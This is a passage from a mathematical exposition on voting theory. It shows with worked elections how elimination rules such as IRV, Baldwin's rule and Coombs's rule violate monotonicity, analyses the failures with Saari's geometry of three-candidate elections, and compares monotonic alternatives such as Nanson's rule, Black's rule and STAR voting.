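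| C | 8 + 8*s* | 8 + 8*s* |

Before the change, C is one point behind B and further behind A, whatever the value of *s*. So C drops out, and A beats B by 18 to 9.

After the change, B has the lowest score if 6 + 11*s* is less than 8 + 8*s*, which means *s* < 2/3. B then drops out, and C beats A by 14 to 13. The same 14 voters preferred C to A before the change, but C had not reached the final.

Here are the scores before and after the change under the three best-known sets of points:

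| | Plurality (*s* = 0) | Borda (*s* = 1/2) | Anti-plurality (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, then 13 | 15.5, then 17 | 21, then 21 |
| B | 9, then 6 | 13, then 11.5 | 17, then 17 |
| C | 8, then 8 | 12, then 12 | 16, then 16 |
| Winner | A, then C | A, then C | A, then A |

Under anti-plurality, the three voters don't change any candidate's score, because they only reorder their top two candidates. The proof needs another election for the values of *s* that this one does not cover.

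### An election for every *s* above 1/3

The second election has 21 voters. This time three voters who rank A last move A up to second place, changing CBA to CAB:

| Ballot | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| After | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 0 |

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 + 6*s* | 8 + 9*s* |
| B | 6 + 9*s* | 6 + 6*s* |
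| C | 7 + 6*s* | 7 + 6*s* |

On the original ballots, C scores one point less than A for every value of *s*, and scores less than B if 7 + 6*s* < 6 + 9*s*, which means *s* > 1/3. In that case C is eliminated and A beats B by 12 to 9. After the change, B scores one point less than C for every value of *s*, so B is eliminated and C beats A by 11 to 10.

| | Plurality (*s* = 0) | Borda (*s* = 1/2) | Anti-plurality (*s* = 1) |
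|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, then 8 | 11, then 12.5 | 14, then 17 |
| B | 6, then 6 | 10.5, then 9 | 15, then 12 |
| C | 7, then 7 | 10, then 10 | 13, then 13 |
| Winner | C, then C | A, then C | A, then C |

Every value of *s* from 0 to 1 is below 2/3 or above 1/3, so at least one of the two elections produces a failure, which proves the theorem. Both elections produce a failure when *s* is between 1/3 and 2/3, as it is for the Borda count.

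When the BAC voters in the 27-ballot election move A from second place to first, their last choice wins, whereas when the CBA voters in the 21-ballot election move A from last place to second, their favourite wins. Lepelley and colleagues show that under anti-plurality elimination an upward failure always benefits the voters who cause it. Only a change in last places can affect the elimination, so these voters must have ranked A last, and they prefer any other winner.

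### One election for all values at once

Combining the two swaps produces a stronger result. If equal numbers of voters make each swap, *s* cancels out of B's loss. Two voters changing BAC to ABC cost B 2 − 2*s* points, and two changing CBA to CAB cost B another 2*s*, which makes exactly 2 points in total. The following election with 25 voters uses this:

| Ballot | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
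|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| After | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 7*s* | 12 + 7*s* |
| B | 8 + 9*s* | 6 + 9*s* |
| C | 7 + 9*s* | 7 + 9*s* |

For every *s* from 0 to 1, C has the lowest score before the change and B has the lowest score after it. A therefore beats B by 15 to 10 on the original ballots but loses to C by 13 to 12 on the changed ones. Even a rule that chose *s* after seeing the ballots would still elect A from the original ballots and C from the changed ones.

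The failure can also occur in large electorates, since multiplying every entry by 1,000 gives 25,000 voters and the same winners. It can occur with more than three candidates too, if the method eliminates them one at a time. If every voter ranks a fourth candidate, D, last, then D has the lowest score and is eliminated first, as long as a first place is worth more than a last place. The three-candidate election then proceeds as before.

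### Baldwin's rule and Coombs's rule

Lowest-score elimination with Borda points is also known as Baldwin's rule. *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* cites a 1926 work by Baldwin for it and says its main attraction is that it always elects a Condorcet winner, because such a candidate's Borda score is always above the average and so never the lowest. Felsenthal and Nurmi conclude that Baldwin's rule can violate monotonicity only when there is no Condorcet winner, which with three candidates and no pairwise ties means a majority cycle. All three elections above contain a majority cycle.

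Felsenthal and Nurmi demonstrate the failure with a 20-voter example by Fishburn. The ballots are 8 ABC, 5 BCA, 5 CAB and 2 CBA. With half a point for second place, A has 10.5 points, B has 10 and C has 9.5, so C drops out and A beats B by 13 to 7. If the two CBA voters change to CAB, moving A above B, A rises to 11.5 points and B falls to 9. B now drops out, and C beats A by 12 to 8. The same ballots produce a failure for any second-place score *s* between 2/5 and 2/3, but not for plurality or anti-plurality elimination.

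Coombs's rule drops the candidate with the most last places, but it stops as soon as one candidate has a majority of first preferences. Some writers do not distinguish it from anti-plurality elimination, which does not stop for a majority. Felsenthal and Nurmi give an example where the two rules elect different candidates. Out of 100 voters, 26 vote ABC, 25 ACB, 25 BCA and 24 CBA. Coombs's rule elects A immediately with 51 first preferences. Anti-plurality elimination drops A, whom the other 49 voters rank last, and B then beats C by 51 to 49.

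A failure of anti-plurality elimination is therefore not automatically a failure of Coombs's rule, because the majority stop might intervene. It does not intervene in the 21-ballot election. A has 8 first preferences, B has 6 and C has 7, both before and after the change, and a majority would be 11. The last places determine the elimination:

| | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 | 6 | 8 | C drops out, A beats B |
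| After | 4 | 9 | 8 | B drops out, C beats A |

Coombs's rule therefore also violates monotonicity. Stopping the count once a candidate has a majority of first preferences would not make any other lowest-score elimination rule monotonic, because no candidate reaches the required 13 first preferences in the 25-voter election.

Lepelley and colleagues prove that upward failure cannot occur under anti-plurality elimination when preferences are single-peaked. Nobody ranks the centrist last, so the centrist always reaches the final. The centrist wins it unless an outer candidate has a majority of first preferences, in which case that candidate also reaches the final and wins. Either way the Condorcet winner wins, and raising a Condorcet winner cannot make that candidate lose. Downward failure remains possible, which is the reverse of the pattern under IRV.

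Downward failures also have their own direct mechanism. Swapping B below C leaves A's score and the majority between A and B unchanged, but C gains points and may overtake A. Lepelley and colleagues show this with the 100-voter profile that contains all six ballots. Under anti-plurality elimination, C drops out with 38 last places, against 37 for A and 25 for B, and A then beats B. If two ABC voters change to ACB, C has only 36 last places, so A drops out instead, and B beats C by 63 to 37. By moving B down, two voters who ranked A first have made B win instead of A. Unlike the downward failures of IRV, this one gives the voters who cause it a worse result.

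Baldwin's rule can fail in the same direction. Felsenthal and Nurmi give a 29-voter example in which the Borda scores are 14 for A, 16 for B and 13.5 for C. C drops out, and A beats B by 15 to 14. When two BCA voters change to CBA, B's score falls to 15 and C's rises to 14.5. A then drops out, and B beats C by 16 to 13.

### What the proof assumes

On a strict ranking, moving A above B also pushes B down. Ballots that allow ties can separate these two effects. Delemazure and Peters (2024), in *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, compare two ways of counting such ballots under IRV. Approval-IRV gives a full vote to every candidate tied for first place on a ballot, while Split-IRV divides one vote equally among them.

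In the 27-ballot election, suppose the three BAC voters first move A level with B, and only later put A ahead:

| The three voters' ballots | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above A | 10 | 9 | 8 | A beats B, 18 to 9 |
| A and B tied, Approval-IRV | 13 | 9 | 8 | A beats B, 18 to 6 |
| A and B tied, Split-IRV | 11.5 | 7.5 | 8 | C beats A, 14 to 13 |
| A above B | 13 | 6 | 8 | C beats A, 14 to 13 |

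Under Approval-IRV, A gains three votes, B loses none, and A still wins. A loses only when B's score drops. Under Split-IRV, each tied ballot takes half a vote from B, which is already enough to eliminate B.

Delemazure and Peters prove that Approval-IRV is the only lowest-score elimination rule that agrees with IRV on strict rankings and never makes a winner lose by rising into a tie in this way. But it still violates full monotonicity, because voters can submit strict rankings, and on those ballots it is identical to IRV. Voters can safely raise A into a tie, but the failure returns if they then raise A above the tie.

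The proof also relies on a candidate's survival depending on the other candidates' scores. In the 27-ballot election, C's score never changes, but C survives after the change because B has fallen below C. A fixed threshold would treat C the same way both times. With Borda points, the average score is 13.5 and C's score is 12 both before and after the change, so average-score elimination removes C in either case. *Comparing Two Ways for Eliminating Candidates in Three-Alternative Elections* finds that average-score elimination can reduce monotonicity failures across sequential scoring rules, but that it elects the Condorcet winner less often.

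Finally, the majority vote must be able to reverse the order of the scores. After the change in the 27-ballot election, A is five points ahead of C at every *s*, but C wins the final. If the higher original score decided between the finalists, the candidate with the highest score would always win, so the elimination would make no difference and the method would be monotonic.

Yet Lepelley and colleagues note that this majority vote also prevents all these methods, including IRV, from electing a candidate who loses to both rivals head to head.

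### What else elimination gives up

Smith also showed that points methods lose separability when they use elimination. A method is separable if, whenever it ranks one candidate above another for each of two groups of voters, it ranks them the same way for the combined group. One-stage points methods are separable because the two groups' scores add up.

Miller's profile shows how IRV violates it. One district has 32 ABC, 38 BCA and 30 CAB voters, and A wins after C drops out. In a second district, 60 people vote ACB and 40 vote CAB, so A wins with a majority. Combining the districts gives A 92 first preferences, C 70 and B 38. B drops out, all 38 ballots go to C, and C wins by 108 to 92, even though A won both districts. As with monotonicity violations, the cause is a change in who drops out. C's large majority over A in the first district had no effect there because C never reached the final,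 but it decides the combined election.

Smith found that elimination rules satisfy some very weak forms of monotonicity and separability, though these properties probably do not define the rules. According to Delemazure and Peters, finding conditions that single out elimination by points from all other voting methods is a very long-standing open problem.

Elimination may also have a benefit, which is to make an election harder to manipulate. Davies, Narodytska and Walsh (2012), in *Eliminating the Weakest Link*, regard monotonicity as a significant part of what is given up in exchange. They prove that it is NP-hard for a single voter to work out how to make a chosen candidate win under anti-plurality elimination or Coombs's rule, and earlier work had shown the same for IRV and Baldwin's rule. NP-hard means, roughly, that no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the problem grows. But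 these results concern elections with an unlimited number of candidates. With three candidates, a voter who knows how everyone else will vote can try all six possible ballots.

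## Saari's geometry of three-candidate elections

The mathematician Donald Saari developed a geometric approach that helps show why suitable ballots are available at every value of *s*, and whether a failure needs finely balanced numbers. The elections used to prove Smith's theorem show only that failures exist.

Saari presented his geometry of three-candidate elections in two books, *Geometry of Voting* (1994) and *Basic Geometry of Voting* (1995). Merlin's review of both, *La théorie des choix collectifs à portée de tous !* (2003), lists the effect of changes in voters' preferences among the questions they cover. A later handbook chapter by Saari, also titled *Geometry of Voting*, applies the approach to runoffs as well. Saari's *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999) mentions monotonicity only briefly, as a matter of changes between profiles, and leaves the analysis to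 other work. But combining Saari's geometry with the swaps in the proof of Smith's theorem gives a picture of how monotonicity fails.

### From ballots to a point in a triangle

Saari describes a profile by the share of voters who cast each of the six possible ballots. The shares add up to 1, so any five of them determine the sixth, and the space of profiles has five dimensions. Electorates of 66 and 66,000 voters with the same shares occupy the same point.

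A positional count turns the six shares into three scores. If we divide each score by the total number of points awarded, we get three numbers, *q*A, *q*B and *q*C, that also add up to 1. Writing each ballot's name for its share, A's number is

*q*A = [ABC + ACB + *s*(BAC + CAB)] / (1 + *s*),

and the other two have the same form. The formula is linear in the shares, so equal changes in the ballots always move the result by equal amounts.

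Three numbers that add up to 1 fix a point in an equilateral triangle. The point lies at a candidate's corner if that candidate has the entire score, and at the centre if all three tie. The lines *q*A = *q*B, *q*A = *q*C and *q*B = *q*C divide the triangle into 13 regions. Six are small triangles, one for each strict ranking. Six are line segments on which two candidates tie, and the last is the centre.

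Here is a profile of 66 voters:

| Ballot | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 18 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

A has 25 first preferences, B has 22 and C has 19, so their plurality shares are *q*A = 0.379, *q*B = 0.333 and *q*C = 0.288. If the triangle has corner A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0.5, 0.866), these shares give the point (*q*B + *q*C/2, 0.866 × *q*C) = (0.477, 0.249). This point is just below and to the left of the centre, (0.5, 0.289), in the region for the ranking A, B, C.

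Other values of *s* give other points:

| | Plurality (*s* = 0) | Borda (*s* = 1/2) | Anti-plurality (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q*A | 0.379 | 0.364 | 0.356 |
| *q*B | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| *q*C | 0.288 | 0.303 | 0.311 |

As *s* rises from 0 to 1, the point moves along a straight line, which Saari calls the procedure line. In this profile the line runs towards the centre and stays inside one region, so every positional method ranks the candidates A, B, C. In other profiles it crosses several regions. In *Mathematics and Voting*, Saari (2008) reports that the ranking depends on *s* with probability 0.69 in a close three-candidate election with many voters.

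### The failure as a horizontal move

For lowest-score elimination, we only need to know who is last. Segments from each corner to the centre split the triangle into three equal parts. C is last in the bottom part, B in the left part and A in the right part.

Moving A above B leaves C's score unchanged. Since the point's height depends only on that score, the point moves horizontally to the left, parallel to the side between A and B. If four BAC voters change to ABC and four CBA voters change to CAB, B's score falls by 4 at every value of *s*. Under plurality, this change moves the point from (0.477, 0.249) to (0.417, 0.249). The point crosses the segment where B and C tie for last place, so B replaces C in last place.

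The triangle alone does not show who wins the final. We also need the head-to-head results, because profiles with the same scores can have different majorities. On the original ballots, A beats B by 40 to 26. C beats A by 34 to 32 both before and after the change. The change moves the point closer to A's corner but makes A lose the election.

Saari also uses the triangle to count votes, by writing the number of voters with each ranking in that ranking's region. Voters to the left of the vertical line through the centre prefer A to B, and those to its right prefer B to A. A voter who raises A past B crosses this line, near the bottom when BAC becomes ABC and near the top when CBA becomes CAB. Neither change crosses the line between voters who prefer A to C and those who prefer C to A.

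### Why suitable profiles exist

The failure needs an awkward combination: C must have the lowest score and yet beat A head to head, while A beats B. Saari explains how scores and majorities can conflict like this by building every profile from four kinds of component:

| Component | Change to the ballots | Effect on scores | Effect on majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | One more of each ballot | None on the gaps | None on the margins |
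| Basic, for A | One more ABC and ACB, one fewer BCA and CBA | A gains 2 points, B and C lose 1 each | A gains on both rivals |
| Condorcet | One more ABC, BCA and CAB, one fewer ACB, BAC and CBA | None | A gains on B, B on C, and C on A |
| Reversal, for A | One more of each ballot with A first or last, two fewer of each with A second | None if *s* = 1/2; otherwise A's score shifts relative to both rivals | None |

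The Basic and Reversal components also come in versions for B and C, and any component can appear in a fractional or negative amount.

The 66-voter profile contains 11 of each ballot, two Basic components for A, one for B, and five Condorcet components. The Basic components put the scores in the order A, B, C, three points apart. On their own, they would also make A beat C by 8 votes. Each Condorcet component shifts that margin by 2 votes toward C, so the five together make C beat A by 2 votes without changing any candidate's score.

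The profile extends one of Saari's examples, which has 42 voters and the same components except for 7 of each ballot instead of 11. The scores and majorities in that example are in the right order for a monotonicity failure, but it has only three BAC ballots and no CBA ballots, so swapping all of them would at most bring B level with C. Adding four more of each ballot leaves the gaps and margins unchanged and supplies enough voters to make the swaps. The same step works for any profile with the right scores and majorities. Each extra set of six ballots provides one more BAC ballot and one more CBA ballot to swap, while the gap between B and C stays fixed and the shares move closer to a complete tie.

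Profiles with the right scores and majorities exist at every *s*. For any *s* other than 1/2, Saari proved that every ranking by score can occur with every set of results in the three head-to-head contests. With 13 rankings and 27 sets of results, that makes 351 combinations. This is possible partly because two gaps between scores and three head-to-head margins make five numbers, and the space of profiles has five dimensions. Unless *s* is 1/2, no equation links the five numbers, so we can choose them separately. They have to be small, because no ballot's share can be negative, but around a complete tie, where each ballot has a sixth of the votes, every share has room to rise or fall.

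Merlin illustrates this independence with a single pair under plurality. A head-to-head tie between A and C is compatible with all 13 rankings by first preferences, because B's voters can make up any difference between the two as long as neither has more than half of the first preferences. By continuity, a narrow win for either candidate is also compatible with every ranking.

### Why Borda elimination fails only in cycles

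At *s* = 1/2, a candidate's score is the Borda score, which is half the votes the candidate receives in the two head-to-head contests, because a candidate ranked first on a ballot beats two rivals there and a candidate ranked second beats one. A Condorcet winner gets more than *n*/2 votes in each contest, and so scores more than *n*/2. Since *n*/2 is also the average Borda score, a Condorcet winner is above average and cannot be last.

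Suppose that A wins under Borda elimination and then loses after rising on some ballots. As in any upward failure, A beats B and C beats A on the original ballots. C has the lowest Borda score on those ballots, so C is not the Condorcet winner, and B must beat C (leaving aside pairwise ties). The majorities therefore form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. All three remain after the change, so downward failures also occur only in cycles.

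Saari's decomposition separates the cyclic part of the result from the rest. In the 66-voter profile, A beats B by 14 votes, B beats C by 14, and C beats A by 2. Subtracting the cyclic part, which is 10 votes from each margin, leaves A ahead of B by 4, B ahead of C by 4, and A ahead of C by 8. These margins are consistent with one another, and their order is the Borda ranking. Saari treats the three original margins as a point in a cube, and the subtraction as projecting that point onto a plane. Borda scores depend only on the projected point, whereas the final also depends on the original point's distance from the plane.

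For values of *s* other than 1/2, even close to it, a failure does not need a cycle. In this profile of 19 voters, C is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by 10 to 9:

| Ballot | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

With *s* = 0.4, A scores 9.2, B 8.8 and C 8.6. C drops out, and A beats B 10 to 9. If the only BAC voter changes to ABC, B's score falls to 8.2. B drops out instead, and C beats A 10 to 9. Under Borda elimination, C survives the first stage and wins in both cases.

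The cause is the seven ACB ballots and seven BCA ballots, which are exact opposites. Each ACB/BCA pair cancels out in every head-to-head contest and gives A and B one point each. C gets 2*s* points from the pair, which is one point with Borda scores but only 0.8 when *s* is 0.4, so seven pairs leave C 1.4 points behind A and B. This effect of the Reversal component is why positional methods other than Borda can eliminate a Condorcet winner.

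Saari uses the decomposition to argue for the ordinary Borda count, without elimination. He argues that opposite ballots should cancel, and so should a group of three ballots such as ABC, BCA and CAB, in which each candidate is first, second and third once. Merlin presents these cancellations as assumptions, and the second is more contentious because removing such a group can reverse a majority between two candidates. The algebra holds whether or not one accepts these assumptions, and it also shows why Borda elimination violates monotonicity. In the 66-voter profile, the ordinary Borda count elects A both before and after the eight voters move A up. Borda elimination switches from A to C because its final is a majority vote between two candidates, which includes the cyclic part that the Borda scores leave out.

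### Failures fill regions

Every condition for the failure is a strict inequality: C scores less than A and B, A beats B and C beats A head-to-head, and enough voters can move A past B to drop B's score below C's. A small enough change in the vote shares leaves all these conditions true, so every profile that meets them is surrounded by others that are also vulnerable. Together these profiles fill a region with volume in the five-dimensional space, so the failure doesn't depend on an exact balance of votes.

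Multiplying the 66-voter profile by 1,000 gives 66,000 ballots. Any 499 of them could then change in any way, and the profile would still be vulnerable to upward failure at every value of *s*. The point crosses a tie when A rises, but it does not have to start or end near one.

Saari and Valognes (1998), in *Geometry, Voting, and Paradoxes*, similarly find that conflicts between scores and majorities are common and persist under small changes in the profile, even when voters use only three of the six possible ballots.

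Under IRV, an upward failure requires every candidate to have more than a quarter of the first preferences. The points that meet this condition form a small triangle around the centre of the full one, with sides a quarter as long and a sixteenth of the area. Morton draws the third of it in which C is last, using A's and B's shares as the axes, and finds an area of 1/96, compared with 1/2 for all possible results. These areas do not give the probability of a failure. A failure also requires C to beat A head to head, which first preferences alone do not determine, and Morton notes that estimating likelihood requires a model of which elections occur.

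### A compromise between plurality and a runoff

Duddy (2017), in *Geometry of run-off elections*, shows geometrically that runoffs violate monotonicity and are open to the no-show paradox. The two problems involve different movements in the plurality triangle. When a voter raises A from second place to first, moving B down to second, the point shifts parallel to a side, while a new ballot moves it straight towards the corner of that voter's first choice. Duddy also uses the geometry to identify a new monotonic rule that lies between plurality and a runoff.

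The triangle limits any compromise of this kind that elects the plurality leader unless the runner-up beats the leader head to head and the first-preference shares satisfy some further condition. Suppose that A leads, B is just ahead of C, and both have between a quarter and a third of the first preferences. Suppose also that A beats B and C beats A head to head. Plurality, a runoff and the compromise all elect A. If a few BAC voters now put A first, C becomes the runner-up. C beats A, but a monotonic rule must still elect A. More BAC voters can then do the same until A has almost half of the first preferences, and A must win throughout. A monotonic compromise can therefore never elect a runner-up who has a third or less of the first preferences.

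A simple rule that stays exactly within this limit holds a runoff only when two candidates each have more than a third of the first preferences, and otherwise elects the leader. Raising the winner cannot lift a rival above a third, so it cannot bring a new opponent into the runoff. This rule is average-score elimination with plurality scores, since a third is the average share.

The drawback is that the rule does not count second choices in many close three-way contests. In Miller's 100-voter profile, B is the only candidate with more than a third of the first-choice votes and wins at once, although 62 voters prefer A to B.

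## Multi-stage methods that stay monotonic

With three candidates, average-score elimination with plurality scores is monotonic because a candidate has to pass a fixed threshold, a third of the first preferences, to stay in the count. The same reasoning applies to every other set of positional scores, including the Borda scores used in Nanson's rule. Two other kinds of multi-stage method are monotonic for different reasons.

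### Average-score elimination

Each ballot gives out 1 + *s* points, so with *n* voters and three candidates the average score is always *n*(1 + *s*)/3. Voters can't change that number by reordering their ballots. Once the rule has removed everyone at or below the average, either one candidate remains and wins, or two remain and a majority chooses between them. (If all three are exactly on the average, the result is a three-way tie.)

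Felsenthal and Nurmi use the fixed average to prove that Nanson's rule is monotonic with three candidates, and their argument works for any *s* from 0 to 1. Suppose A wins and some voters then raise A. A's score rises or stays the same, and neither rival's score can rise. A therefore stays above the average, and any rival at or below it stays there. This leaves two cases:

- If A was the only candidate above the average, A still is, and wins.
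- If A and B were both above it, C drops out again. B may now drop out as well, which makes A the winner at once. Otherwise A meets B again and does at least as well as before.

Raising A out of an exact three-way tie is also safe. Either no score changes, or A alone moves above the average.

Here is the 27-ballot election under Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, with an average Borda score of 13.5. Three voters change their ballots from BAC to ABC:

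| | A | B | C | Baldwin's rule | Nanson's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.5 | 13 | 12 | C drops out, A beats B | B and C drop out, A wins |
| After | 17 | 11.5 | 12 | B drops out, C beats A | B and C drop out, A wins |

A also wins before and after the change under average-score elimination with any other *s*, because A is the only candidate above the average of 9 + 9*s* both times.

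Felsenthal and Nurmi also compare the two rules on the 29-voter profile in which B wins under Baldwin's rule by losing support. Under Nanson's rule, B wins from the start because only B's score, 16, is above the average of 14.5. When two voters lower B, B's score falls to 15 and C's rises only to 14.5, so B wins again.

The proof depends on removing candidates who are exactly on the average. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, use the name "strict Nanson rule" for the version that removes only those strictly below it. Here is a nine-voter profile in which that version fails:

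| Ballot | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three candidates have 4.5 points, so both versions give a three-way tie. If the BAC voter changes to ABC, A has 5 points, B has 4 and C still has 4.5. Nanson's rule removes B and C, and A wins. The strict version removes only B, and C then beats A by 5 to 4, so moving up on one ballot has turned A from a joint winner into a loser. With three candidates, the strict version can violate monotonicity only when the change starts from an exact three-way tie like this one.

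Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, show that when the majorities form a cycle and no two margins are equal, Nanson's rule elects the candidate with the narrowest defeat. Condorcet proposed the same solution for three candidates. In the 27-ballot election, A beats B by 9 votes, B beats C by 7, and C beats A by 1, so A wins. Raising A on some ballots can only narrow A's defeat or widen B's, so A still wins.

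### New voters who rank the winner first

Felsenthal and Nurmi extend their proof to voters who join the election and rank A first. Each new ballot raises the average Borda score by half a point and gives half a point to the candidate it ranks second, so no rival of A gains relative to the average. Nanson's rule therefore satisfies positive involvement with three candidates.

This part of the argument does not work for every *s*. A new ballot raises the average by (1 + *s*)/3, which is less than *s* whenever *s* is above 1/2. The candidate in second place then gains on the average and may pass it. Take anti-plurality scores and these 16 voters:

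| Ballot | ABC | BAC | BCA | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

A and B have 11 points each and C has 10, so the average is 10.67. C is below it and drops out, and A beats B by 9 to 7. If three more voters vote ACB, A has 14 points, B has 11 and C has 13, and the average is 12.67. Now B drops out and C beats A by 10 to 9, so adding three voters who rank A first makes A lose. Average-score elimination with anti-plurality scores therefore violates positive involvement, although it is monotonic. IRV satisfies positive involvement but is not monotonic.

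### Why the proof stops at three candidates

With three candidates, there is only one count in which a third candidate's score matters. With four, Nanson's rule may need a second such count, and its average depends on who survived the first. Felsenthal and Nurmi show how this can go wrong with 43 voters:

| Ballot | ABDC | ACBD | ACDB | BACD | BDCA | CADB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 9 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 13 |

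The Borda count for four candidates gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and for three candidates this example uses 2, 1 and 0. Five voters then raise A from second place to first, changing BACD to ABCD:

| | A | B | C | D | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, first count | 84 | 65 | 67 | 42 | 64.5 | D drops out |
| Before, second count | 50 | 37 | 42 | | 43 | B and C drop out, A wins |
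| After, first count | 89 | 60 | 67 | 42 | 64.5 | B and D drop out, C beats A |

C has 67 points in the first count on both sets of ballots, and D's low score pulls the average below that. On the original ballots, C drops out in the second count, one point short of the average. On the changed ballots, B drops out in the first count, so C goes straight to a final against A and wins 22 to 21.

A much smaller change can have the same effect. In another four-candidate example from Felsenthal and Nurmi, with 36 voters, the winner loses after one voter moves that candidate from third place to second. Baldwin's rule fails on the same ballots. Felsenthal and Nurmi also construct elections where each rule fails and the other does not, so neither is always safer with more than three candidates. Neither rule fails this way when there is a Condorcet winner.

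### What the threshold costs

The cost that Lepelley and Smaoui found in *Comparing Two Ways for Eliminating Candidates in Three-Alternative Elections* (2019) was that average-score elimination elects the Condorcet winner less often. Plurality scores show why. Suppose 100 voters cast these ballots:

| Ballot | ABC | BCA | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 40 | 32 | 28 |

Only A has more than the average of 33.3 first preferences, so A wins without a final. IRV would remove only C, and B would then beat A by 60 to 40. B also beats C by 72 to 28, so B is the Condorcet winner.

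A is a particularly poor choice here because sixty voters rank A last and A would lose to either rival head to head. Unlike lowest-score elimination, average-score elimination can elect such a candidate, because it sometimes skips the final.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. B has less than a third of the first preferences, so no monotonic compromise between plurality and a runoff could elect B. A rule has to use more of each ranking to do better.

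Nanson's rule does use the whole ranking, and it avoids both problems. A Condorcet winner's Borda score is always above the average, and the score of a candidate who loses to both rivals is always below it. The rule removes exactly those candidates whose Borda scores are too low for a Condorcet winner. Goto and Nakada credit Smith with showing that, among elimination methods based on scores, only those using Borda scores always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one.

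The practical objection is that the count is laborious. Goto and Nakada note that the University of Melbourne and the city of Marquette, Michigan, have used Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, and that Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the count was complex. Computers have made this objection much weaker, though the method is still harder to explain than a runoff.

### Black's rule

Duncan Black's 1948 rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate with the highest Borda score. It has two stages but eliminates no candidates.

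To see that it is monotonic, suppose A wins and some voters then raise A on their ballots. The contests between A's rivals do not change, and no rival does better against A. So no rival can become the Condorcet winner.

If A was the Condorcet winner, A still beats every rival and wins. If there was no Condorcet winner, A won with the highest Borda score. A may now be the Condorcet winner, in which case A wins. Otherwise there is still no Condorcet winner, and A still wins with the highest Borda score, because A's score has risen and no rival's has.

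This argument holds for any number of candidates, so Black's rule, unlike Nanson's, remains monotonic with four or more. The argument uses only the Borda count's monotonicity, so any other monotonic method, such as plurality, could replace the Borda count in the second stage.

Under Black's rule, new ballots can make A lose even if they rank A first. An eight-voter profile that Brandt and colleagues use to compare Condorcet methods has 3 ABC, 1 BCA and 4 CAB ballots. C beats A by 5 to 3, but B and C tie, so there is no Condorcet winner. A therefore wins under Black's rule because it has the highest Borda score, with 5 points against 4.5 for C and 2.5 for B.

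Now one more voter votes ACB. C still beats A, now by 5 to 4, and also beats B by 5 to 4. This makes C the Condorcet winner, so A loses. The new ballot ranked A first, but it also broke the tie between B and C. Raising A on an existing ballot cannot break that tie, because it doesn't change the order of B and C.

Nanson's rule elects C from the original eight ballots. Brandt and colleagues find that with three candidates, it also satisfies a version of participation. But neither rule is separable. They prove that with nine or more voters, under any method that always elects the Condorcet winner, a candidate can win or tie in each of two groups but lose when the groups vote together.

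### A Condorcet winner first, otherwise IRV

IRV could also serve as the second stage. Such a method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the IRV winner if there is not. The election theorist James Green-Armytage described four methods of this general kind in 2011, under the name Condorcet–Hare hybrids. (Hare is an older name for IRV.)

The 27-ballot election shows that the simple version is not monotonic:

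| | A against B | B against C | C against A | First preferences (A, B, C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18 to 9 | 17 to 10 | 14 to 13 | 10, 9, 8 | C drops out, A wins |
| After | 21 to 6 | 17 to 10 | 14 to 13 | 13, 6, 8 | B drops out, C wins |

The majorities form a cycle both before and after the change, so there is no Condorcet winner and IRV decides both times. The hybrid therefore fails in the same way as IRV.

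Checking for a Condorcet winner first prevents the upward failures of IRV in which C is the Condorcet winner. The hybrid elects C immediately, so A has no win to lose. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* says more generally that Condorcet methods satisfy monotonicity when the majorities form a consistent ranking. In a cycle, whether the hybrid is monotonic depends on the second stage. Adding the same check to Baldwin's rule would change nothing, because that rule already elects every Condorcet winner.

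### Ratings followed by a runoff

In STAR voting ("score then automatic runoff"), voters rate each candidate from 0 to 5 stars. The two candidates with the highest totals go to a runoff, which uses the same ballots. Each ballot counts for the finalist the voter rated higher, or for neither if the voter rated them equally.

Suppose A beats B in the runoff, and some voters then give A more stars without changing any other rating. A's total rises, and the totals of B and C stay the same. A still reaches the runoff, and B is still ahead of C, so A meets B again. No voter has moved from A's side to B's, so A wins. With more candidates the proof is the same, because raising A cannot change the order of the others. (Any tie among them has to be settled without using A's ratings.)

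To see what strict rankings add to the problem, suppose that the voters in the 27-ballot election give 4 stars to their first choice, 2 to their second and none to their third. The three BAC voters then change their minds about A. They can put A ahead of B in two ways:

| The three voters' stars for A, B and C | A's total | B's total | C's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 0 (original) | 62 | 52 | 48 | A beats B, 18 to 9 |
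| 5, 4, 0 | 71 | 52 | 48 | A beats B, 21 to 6 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 68 | 46 | 48 | C beats A, 14 to 13 |

In both of the last two rows, the voters end up preferring A to B and B to C. In the first of these rows they only raise A. In the second they also take two stars from B, which lets C into the runoff. The second case does not violate monotonicity for rated ballots, because the voters do more than raise A. But on a strict ranking, voters cannot raise A above B without also lowering B.

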